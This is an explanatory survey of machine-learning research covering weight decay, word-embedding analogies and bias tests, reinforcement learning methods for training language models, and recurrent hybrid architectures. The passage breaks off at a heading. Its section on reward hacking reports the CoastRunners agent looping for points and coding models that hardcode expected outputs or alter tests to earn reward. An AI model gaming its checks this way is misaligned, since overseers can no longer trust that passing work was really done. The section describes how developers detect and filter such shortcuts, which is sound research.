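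The experiments fit this account. In a small batch-normalized network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, λ had almost no effect on test error unless it was very large.

In these networks, weight decay worked, but the usual explanation for it was wrong, as with batch normalization. The new explanation also depends on certain conditions. With Adam, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖ instead of η/‖w‖². The algebra does not apply to a network's last layer, and it applies exactly to few of a typical transformer's weights, because normalization usually comes before a layer's weights rather than directly after them. Verma cites 2023 work by D'Angelo and colleagues in which weight decay operates through opposite mechanisms in overtrained and undertrained networks. If developers replaced normalization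 with a fixed S-shaped function, doubling the weights would again change the output, so the argument from scale invariance would no longer hold.

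## What remains of the findings about analogies and bias in word embeddings?

Developers kept batch normalization and weight decay after the usual explanations for them failed. Most language systems, by contrast, no longer use word embeddings in their original form, and some famous observations about them came largely from a detail of the test. But the idea behind those observations now guides much of the research on what happens inside language models.

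A static word embedding gives each word one vector, typically about 300 numbers long, that stays the same in every sentence. Word2vec, the best-known method, learns vectors that are good at predicting nearby words, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. According to *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), one machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

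*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that each relationship between words has a characteristic offset, or difference between vectors. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the one for "woman", the result is very close to the vector for "queen". Researchers soon used such sums to test the quality of word vectors, and *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) made accuracy on them a goal in designing word2vec.

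### How the analogy rule works

To complete "man is to woman as king is to x", the rule looks for the word x that maximizes

cos(x, king − man + woman)

Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, which roughly measure how royal and how feminine the word is. With the made-up vectors below, king − man + woman is (5, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (5, 2).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
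| king | (5, 1) | 0.98 |
| queen | (5, 4) | 0.96 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.92 |
| woman | (1, 2) | 0.75 |
| mother | (1, 4) | 0.59 |

The word closest to "king" − "man" + "woman" is "king", so the literal answer is that man is to woman as king is to king. Standard programs never give this answer because they exclude the three input words, which leaves "queen" in first place. In this example, the step from man to woman points in the same direction as the step from king to queen but is only a third as long.

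Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, checked how often this happens with word2vec vectors and a standard set of analogies. When he allowed the input words as answers, the closest word was the one in the position of "king" in 93% of cases and "woman" in another 5%.

He also tried rules that ignored or reversed the offset. In one embedding, the normal rule with exclusions was right 60% of the time on average, and choosing the nearest neighbor of the starting word, such as "king", was right about 24% of the time. For plurals, the nearest-neighbor rule reached 70%, and moving in the opposite direction from the offset reached 45%. A noun's plural is often its nearest neighbor, so almost any small step leads to the right answer. If offsets were consistent, reversing the analogies should not affect accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on common capital cities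 from 90% to 53%.

So the original finding is best described as narrowed. The offset carries information, since it more than doubled the average accuracy of the nearest-neighbor rule, but it carries much less than the queen example suggests. It also works better for some relationships than for others, which Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) confirmed in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* by comparing embeddings with human judgments.

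### Doctors and homemakers

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used analogies to show that embeddings contain gender stereotypes. The example in its title became famous well beyond the field. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) repeated that query and similar ones on the same Google News vectors, with and without the exclusion.

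| Query | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

When the input words are excluded, even an unbiased embedding cannot return "doctor". But the answers in the last column do not show that the embedding is unbiased either, because the unrestricted rule repeats an input word for most questions. Allowing the input words cut accuracy on the standard analogy test from 74% to 21%. The famous analogies are therefore poor evidence for or against bias.

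Bolukbasi's team mentioned the exclusion in an appendix and used a different rule for most of their analysis. That rule searches for pairs of words x and y that are close enough to be related in meaning and whose difference x − y points in nearly the same direction as she − he. It cannot pair a word with itself, because the difference would be zero. Nissim and colleagues found that its answers also depended on arbitrary settings. For "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the original settings gave "midwife". A stricter limit on distance gave "nurse" or "doctors", and a larger vocabulary gave "gynecologist", which had fallen just outside the original cutoff of 50,000 words.

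People's expectations distorted the results further. In 2019 Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police". They had accidentally entered the query backwards and had actually found "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They still found examples that seemed to support their hypothesis because they chose them from a list of top answers. They corrected the query in later versions.

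### A test of association

Better evidence that embeddings contain human-like biases came from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair one group of words with another. The adapted version, the Word Embedding Association Test or WEAT, replaces reaction times with cosines. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, it computes

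s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where the averages run over the words a in A and b in B. It then compares two sets of target words, X and Y:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over both)

With male and female names as the targets and words about careers and families as the attributes, d was 1.81 out of a maximum of 2. People had scored 0.72 on the corresponding psychological test, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because one measures differences between people's reaction times and the other measures differences between words. Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tested, including harmless ones such as finding flowers more pleasant than insects (d = 1.50).

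The vectors also reflected facts about society. Across 50 occupations, how strongly an occupation's name was associated with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women. These results do not depend on the analogy rule, and the team got similar ones with a second embedding trained on different text.

The size of the scores is less reliable. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and other researchers found that WEAT's results depend on the choice of words.

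### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They took ten pairs of words, such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and found that one direction, g, accounted for most of the variation among these differences. They measured a word's gender bias by its cosine with g. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were closest to the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" to the male end.

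To remove the bias from a word that should be neutral, they subtracted the part of its vector that lies along g and rescaled the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, like "babysit", was equally close to both. Afterward, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotypes, compared with 19% before. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

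Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of the information about gender remained after debiasing. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original embedding, trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of them, and had it predict whether each of the other 4,000 had originally leaned male or female. It was right 88.88% of the time, compared with 98.25% on the original vectors and 50% by chance. Accuracy was 96.53% for a second debiasing method, which tries to confine gender to one coordinate during training and then drops that coordinate.

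This is less surprising given how little debiasing removes. The average occupation in Bolukbasi's data had a cosine of only 0.08 with the gender direction, so that direction accounted for less than 1% of the vector's squared length. Removing it leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so a program that screens résumés could still learn to treat these words alike.

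Some of the associations that the classifier recovered were not prejudice. The words most biased toward women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and a useful embedding should probably retain their obvious connection to women. Still, the experiment shows that making words neutral along one direction is not enough to make an embedding neutral. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

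### Do biased embeddings make biased applications?

Much of this research assumed that a less biased embedding would lead to fairer software. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, and knew of no earlier test. They made many versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings, some more biased than the original and some less, by changing the balance of the training text or moving the vectors after training. They then used each version in a complete system and compared its WEAT score with the system's errors for different groups.

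One task was coreference, working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. A biased system makes more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when it refers to a nurse. The other task was detecting hate speech, in English and Spanish. On coreference, word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, but fastText showed none. On hate speech, most conditions showed no correlation, and a few showed a negative one. Before any modification, the English hate-speech detector using fastText was 10 points more precise for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points less precise for abuse aimed at men.

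Later work found that the two tests measured different things, which explained part of the problem. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took the words for WEAT from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 between groups in coreference performance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

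WEAT scores therefore predict application bias only in special cases, so developers cannot use them instead of testing the application. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend WEAT for studying bias in human writing, which is close to how Caliskan's team used it.

### When a word's vector depends on its sentence

In 2018 researchers introduced ELMo, GPT and BERT, which compute a new vector for a word each time it appears. "Bank" gets different vectors in sentences about rivers and about loans. Transformers still begin by looking up a static embedding, one fixed vector for each token, but later layers change that vector according to the context.

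This left the bias tests without a single vector per word to measure. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) inserted the WEAT words into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and compared the sentence vectors. The table gives some of their effect sizes. The first column of results uses averages of static GloVe vectors.

| Association | GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
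|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male names with careers, female names with families | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The newer models appear less biased, but the harmless preference for flowers also shrank, which suggests that the test had become less sensitive. The results were also inconsistent. GPT showed a strong association of men with science and women with the arts (p = 0.0001), but none when mathematics replaced science (p = 0.89). May and colleagues concluded that their test can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and that cosine similarity may not suit these models.

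Other researchers stopped comparing vectors. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) used the probabilities that a model assigns to words in sentences such as "she likes science". Later benchmarks tested whether a model preferred more stereotypical sentences to less stereotypical ones. The link between measured bias and behavior in applications remained weak. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), one internal measure of a language model's bias correlated strongly with bias in applications when both used the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation when the researchers computed it on a different dataset. A review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) similarly reports that a model's bias score can change while its behavior in applications stays the same.

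### Concepts as directions

The most durable idea from this period is that concepts can correspond to directions. Interpretability researchers now look for these directions inside language models, often with a method similar to Bolukbasi's. They collect inputs that differ in one respect, such as true and false statements, and compare the model's internal vectors. They can then add or remove the direction and see whether the output changes, which is stronger evidence than finding the word nearest to a sum of word vectors. In 2023 Jack Merullo and colleagues reported that language models sometimes use similar vector addition to retrieve facts such as a country's capital.

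Gonen and Goldberg's result applies here too. Even if a direction is a good indicator of a concept and removing it changes a model's behavior, the rest of the vector may still contain enough information to recover the concept.

Recent theory explains why training on text produces directions at all. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec in effect compresses a large table, as *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts. The entry for words i and j is log M(i, j), where

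M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))

This ratio shows how many times more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, analyze a model in which words have attributes, such as royal or female, that determine which other words they appear with. Suppose that being royal makes a word 20 times as likely to appear near "throne", and being female makes it 3 times as likely to appear near "dress", whatever its other attributes. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so for every context word j

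log M(queen, j) − log M(king, j) = log M(woman, j) − log M(man, j)

The rows of the table then satisfy the analogy exactly, and the compressed vectors satisfy it approximately. This explains two earlier observations. Analogies work better with log M than with M, and they persist even when researchers remove all of an analogy's word pairs, such as king–queen and man–woman, from the text, because the evidence for the relationship is spread over thousands of other words.

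Since the pattern comes from the statistics of text, other systems that learn from text should show it too. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* extends the analysis to next-token prediction, the task used to train language models, and finds that concepts emerge as the main components of the training data's statistics. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how directions form during training by tracking the cosine between two versions of the same concept direction, such as man to woman and king to queen. These derivations use networks much simpler than real language models, so they make linear directions plausible in real models but don't show that every concept has one.

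Some concepts lie on a circle instead of a line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why the months of the year do so in both word embeddings and large language models. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, and December is as close to January as June is to July. The main components of a co-occurrence table with this symmetry are sines and cosines, which place the months 30 degrees apart. The step from July to August therefore points in the opposite direction to the step from January to February. To solve "January is to February as July is to x", the analogy rule adds the January-to-February step to July, which on an exact circle gives a point closest to June instead of August. The same theory explains why a linear formula can recover a city's location from its vector, so linear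 and circular features can have a common origin in the statistics of language.

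## Which lessons from game-playing and robot reinforcement learning carried over to language models?

The reinforcement learning methods that developers now use to train language models came mostly from work on video games and simulated robots, whereas word embeddings came from research on text.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state s, such as the positions of a robot's joints, and takes an action a, such as applying a force to each joint. A neural network computes the system's policy π(a|s), the probability of each action in that state. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as how far the robot moved forward, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

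The total does not show which of many actions deserve the credit. Researchers therefore train a second network, the value network or critic, to predict the reward still to come from a state, V(s). The advantage of an action is the difference between what followed and that prediction:

A = (reward that followed) − V(s)

If the critic predicted a reward of 100 and the robot collected 90, the advantage is −10, so the action was worse than usual even though the reward was high. Policy gradient methods change the weights in the direction of A∇log π(a|s), which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

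### What each part of PPO was for

Collecting experience is slow, so researchers want to take several training steps on each batch of it. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that collected the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a method for this situation, PPO, which became the most widely used of its kind. It maximizes

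L = E[min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)], where r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

The importance ratio r corrects for the change in policy. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the old one did, that action counts twice. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, typically 0.8 and 1.2. For an action with A = 1, raising r increases the objective only up to 1.2, which removes the incentive to change the policy much based on one batch. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so that training can still correct a bad update. If an action with A = −1 has become 1.5 times as likely, the clipped term is −1.2 and the unclipped term is −1.5. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still changes with r, so training can make the action less likely again.

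The full objective also includes a term that trains the critic and an optional bonus for entropy, or randomness, which keeps the policy trying different actions. A setting called λ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 1, the estimate uses the rewards that followed, so it is right on average but noisy. Lower values replace some of those rewards with the critic's predictions, which are steadier but can be wrong.

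Clipping looked indispensable to PPO in tests on seven simulated robot tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. Without clipping it averaged −0.39, mainly because of an extremely poor result on one task.

### Doubts about the benchmarks

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that such scores prove little. They trained TRPO, the method PPO was meant to simplify, ten times on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. The averages of two groups of five runs differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Some ways of splitting any ten runs will look unequal, so that p-value alone is weak evidence. But according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning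 paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Other differences they found are harder to dismiss. Three public implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, and giving PPO a larger policy network cut its score on another task, Hopper, from 2,790 to 61.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, studied why PPO outperformed TRPO. They found nine details in PPO's standard code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, normalizing the observations and lowering the learning rate over time. They then ran both methods with and without these details.

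| Method | Code-level details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | best combination | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On all three tasks, the details made a larger difference than the choice of method. Clipping was also a poor limit on how far the policy moves. At the first step on each batch, every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect and a large step can carry the policy well outside the clipping range. In the experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. Removing clipping lowered scores only slightly on two tasks, but by about 400 points on Walker2d. Schulman's team kept the learning rate fixed when they removed clipping, while Engstrom's team retuned the rate, which may explain much of the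 difference between their results.

The largest study of the period, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), varied more than 50 design choices at random and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. PPO's loss did best on four of the tasks. The losses with nothing to keep the new policy near the old one did worst. This is compatible with Engstrom's result, because TRPO also limits how far the new policy can move from the old one.

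Papers rarely mentioned one of the most important choices, the size of the starting weights in the policy's last layer. Making them 100 times smaller, so that the robot's first movements hardly depended on what it observed, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Clipping the critic's updates, one of Engstrom's nine details, made results worse. Inside the networks, the tanh function worked best and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, worked worst, whereas Henderson and colleagues had usually found ReLU or a variant of it to be best. So specific recommendations did not always carry over, even between two studies of simulated robots.

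### A language model is an unusual agent

PPO became the standard way to train language models on human preferences. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers scores the finished answer. This setup required developers to keep as many as four large networks in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy.

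In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that much of this machinery solved problems that language models don't have. A robot's policy starts random, but a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so wild updates are less likely. The environment is also completely predictable, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result. And the reward model scores only the whole answer, so they saw no need to estimate the value of a partial one.

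They therefore treated the answer y to a prompt x as a single action and went back to REINFORCE, a method from 1992, which follows the gradient

(R − b)∇log π(y|x)

R is the answer's reward and b is a baseline, here the average reward so far in training. If rewards range from 90 to 100, training without a baseline pushes up the probability of every answer it samples, while training with b = 95 pushes up only those that score above 95. Subtracting b removes much of the noise in the gradient. It does not change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1.

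In their experiments, PPO's reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues had recommended 0.9 for robots. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it helped slightly. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred a model's answer to a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
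|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

PPO's deficit may be overstated. In the Llama dialogue experiment, its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE, which suggests that better tuning would have helped. But the results show that simple methods can work well for language models, which experience with games and robots had given little reason to expect.

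RLOO, the most successful method in the table, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. A robot cannot easily return to the same position and try again, which is one reason to train a critic to predict expected reward. Developers can restart a language model from the same prompt as often as they like, so they can estimate the expected reward directly by averaging the rewards of its answers.

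### How GRPO grades on a curve

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, turned the same idea into the method that most developers adopted, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. Its argument for dropping the critic was mainly practical. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives every token of answer i the advantage

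Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets two answers right, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly on a question the model usually gets wrong. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

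GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, but DeepSeek made only one update per batch in this work. The ratios were therefore 1, apart from rounding, and clipping had no effect.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that methods without a critic have become the default for language models, while critics still dominate elsewhere. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that group averages generally cannot replace a critic in standard reinforcement learning tasks. The old finding that policy gradients need a critic therefore still generally holds outside language models.

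### 400,000 GPU-hours

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did for language models roughly what Andrychowicz's team had done for robots, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems under many different recipes and fitted a curve to each run:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

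R is the share of correct answers on held-out problems after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. R_max is the ceiling that training approaches, C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula distinguishes training recipes that raise the ceiling from those that only approach it with less compute. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, it closely predicted the second half.

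Some details had large effects on the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Others had little effect. For example, replacing the standard deviation in GRPO's formula with that of the whole batch, or not dividing by it at all, gave similar results. Small batches looked better early in training and worse later, so the ranking depended on when the researchers stopped training, as it did with He's object detectors.

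Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Undoing a single choice hardly ever changed the ceiling, even when that choice was the higher-precision last layer, although most choices affected how quickly the model improved. A detail that is decisive in one recipe can thus be nearly redundant in another. The higher-precision layer still helped when they trained a larger model. From three repeated runs, they estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling. Henderson and colleagues had asked for such repetition, but few teams can afford many runs of this length.

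### Importance ratios matter again

Ahmadian's team could drop clipping because their data came from a policy nearly identical to the one being trained. In large systems, the two policies often differ more. To keep their GPUs busy, Khatri and colleagues had some generate answers while others updated the model, so the model being trained could get up to eight updates ahead of the one generating answers. Importance ratios, which correct for this difference, can then move further from 1, so it matters how a method limits them.

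PPO's clipping removes a token from the gradient once its probability ratio has moved too far in the rewarded direction. CISPO, a newer loss, caps the token's weight but always keeps the token in the gradient. In the first round of experiments, replacing clipping with CISPO raised the performance ceiling considerably. In the combined recipe, the two losses reached similar ceilings, but CISPO learned faster and was less sensitive to the choice of limit.

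The ratios also correct for a mismatch that Schulman's team did not have, between the fast program developers use to generate answers and the separate one they use for training. *FP8-RL* (2026) explains that the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical, so the data effectively comes from a different policy than the current one. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token. One remedy is to record which subnetworks are used during generation and use the same ones in training.

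Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16, the usual number format, and reports that switching to the more precise FP16 nearly eliminates it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues instead that the mismatch grows during training along with noise in the gradients. It proposes lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, an early sign of trouble. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary training with a system that has no mismatch and found that the mismatch alone can destabilize training. A high learning rate could still make the problem worse.

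### Entropy collapse

A policy that always chooses the same token has an entropy of zero and stops exploring. *R^3* (2026) reports that entropy in language models often collapses early in training and improvement then stalls, an observation it credits to Ganqu Cui and colleagues. This is a particular problem for GRPO because if all the answers to a question become alike, they earn the same reward and their advantages are zero.

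PPO's symmetric clipping contributes to entropy collapse. If the limit on the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% before clipping takes effect, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, therefore sets a higher upper limit, and many developers have adopted it. Sampling more randomly only delays the collapse, according to research cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

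High entropy is not a goal in itself, however. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that on most benchmarks entropy does not reliably predict performance. It traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and proposes changing their weight in the loss. The concern about exploration carried over from games, but rewarding randomness directly is now only one of several remedies.

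### Critics return for long tasks

Some researchers suspected that poor training had caused critics to fail on language models. *VAPO* (2025) reports that repairing PPO's critic, along with other changes, raised PPO's score on a reasoning test from 5 to 60, 10 points above DAPO's. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds some of the known repairs insufficient and proposes critics that write out their reasoning before estimating a value.

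*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines several simpler fixes, such as restricting the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards and training it on the rewards that actually followed. With one answer per prompt, the method matched or beat group methods, which need several. But the comparison used the same total number of answers for both and did not count the extra computation and memory the critic needs, so it does not show which approach uses fewer resources overall.

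The case for critics is strongest when a task takes many steps. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, sometimes more than 300 in one attempt. A single batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of computer time. The researchers ran only one attempt per task in each batch, which left no group to average over, and used PPO with a critic. The model's success rate on a standard benchmark rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

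The critic does not fully explain the successful run, which also gave partial credit for each automatic check that the model's work passed. An earlier run rewarded only complete success, and the model never improved on its starting point. Still, such tasks have much in common with the ones that critics were designed for. Attempts take substantial resources to repeat, the model does not control the computer's responses, and an early mistake may not show up until hundreds of commands later. Ahmadian's argument against critics was sound for short answers, but it applies less well as language models take on longer work.

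### From a boat race to software tests

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher than human players. Scoring well on the reward signal without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking.

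A language model can do the same to a reward model, by finding answers that score well but that people would not like. The usual defense subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R = (reward model's score) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π_ref is the frozen copy of the original policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because the model's text becomes less coherent without it. Khatri and colleagues left it out, as other large projects have done, because an automatic check on a mathematics answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

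Automatic checks have gaps too. A coding model rewarded for passing a set of tests may be able to earn the reward without solving the problem, by writing the expected outputs directly into its program or by changing the tests. Developers have seen coding models do both. The boat agent found its loop by blind trial and error, whereas a language model was trained on a lot of text about software tests and can reason about how a checker works, so it may find shortcuts that random exploration would miss. Researchers have begun to test whether training also teaches models to seek their grader's approval.

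The kind of partial credit that helped Yang's team gives a model more opportunities of this sort, because the model can earn points from easy checks without completing the task. The team therefore used a language model to audit its training tasks. One pass rejected 5,847 of 15,000 candidate tasks, for reasons that included leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution and checks too weak to confirm that the model had reached the goal.

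## Which ideas were declared obsolete and then came back?

Deep learning researchers have revived other abandoned ideas besides critics. A better loss revived GANs, and dropout helps again when a model's training text repeats. The most important revival is recurrence, which few people expected to matter again in language models after the transformer replaced the LSTM. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers for one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

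### How recurrent layers came to train in parallel

For each token, an attention layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q. It compares the current query with every earlier key and returns a mixture of the values, weighted toward the best matches. It therefore has to store all the earlier keys and values.

A linear recurrent layer adds the same pairs to a single matrix S, whose size never changes:

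Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

output = Sₜqₜ

Suppose the layer has stored v₁ under the key (1, 0) and v₂ under (0, 1). The query (1, 0) then returns exactly v₁. If the layer also stores v₃ under (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns v₁ + 0.6v₃. Perpendicular keys do not interfere, but keys with two entries have only two mutually perpendicular directions.

An LSTM has to process a text in order because its gates depend on the previous hidden state. In a linear layer, each update depends only on the current token, so a program can combine many updates algebraically. As Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, explain, training programs cut the text into chunks. If S is the state at the start of a chunk, the output at position r within it is

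Sqᵣ + Σ (kᵢ · qᵣ)vᵢ

where the sum runs over the chunk's tokens up to r. This sum resembles attention, and a GPU can compute it for all positions at once. Only the state passes from one chunk to the next, so a text of 8,192 tokens in chunks of 64 takes 128 sequential steps.

Gated DeltaNet, a popular current design, adds two gates between 0 and 1:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The gate α fades the whole memory, as the LSTM's forget gate did. The gate β controls replacement. When α and β are both 1 and the key has length 1, the layer erases whatever it stored under that key and writes the new value. Each write now depends on what earlier writes left in memory, so the program must also solve a small system of equations for each chunk. Training remains parallel.

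### What a fixed-size state can hold

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid, a language model it released in March 2026. Each recurrent layer stores about 1 megabyte, however long the text is. A comparable full attention layer needs 512 megabytes at 32,000 tokens (Merrill, Li et al., 2026, *Olmo Hybrid*). Keys in the recurrent layer have 96 entries, so each of its 30 memories has room for at most 96 perpendicular keys. The layer must therefore lose detail from a long text, and purely recurrent models are poor at copying passages and looking things up in a text.

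They are better at tracking a situation that changes step by step, such as the position of a ball under shuffled cups. Olmo Hybrid replaces β with 2β in the erasing term. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, this term becomes

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which swaps two columns of the memory. Transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot follow arbitrarily long sequences of swaps, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a related advantage for hybrids without relying on an unproven conjecture.

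Merrill and colleagues tested this with short programs that swap variables and then use one of them to look up an entry in a list. A small transformer and a purely recurrent network became less accurate as the programs got longer. A hybrid of the two stayed nearly perfect up to the largest size tested, 64 swaps and 64 entries.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

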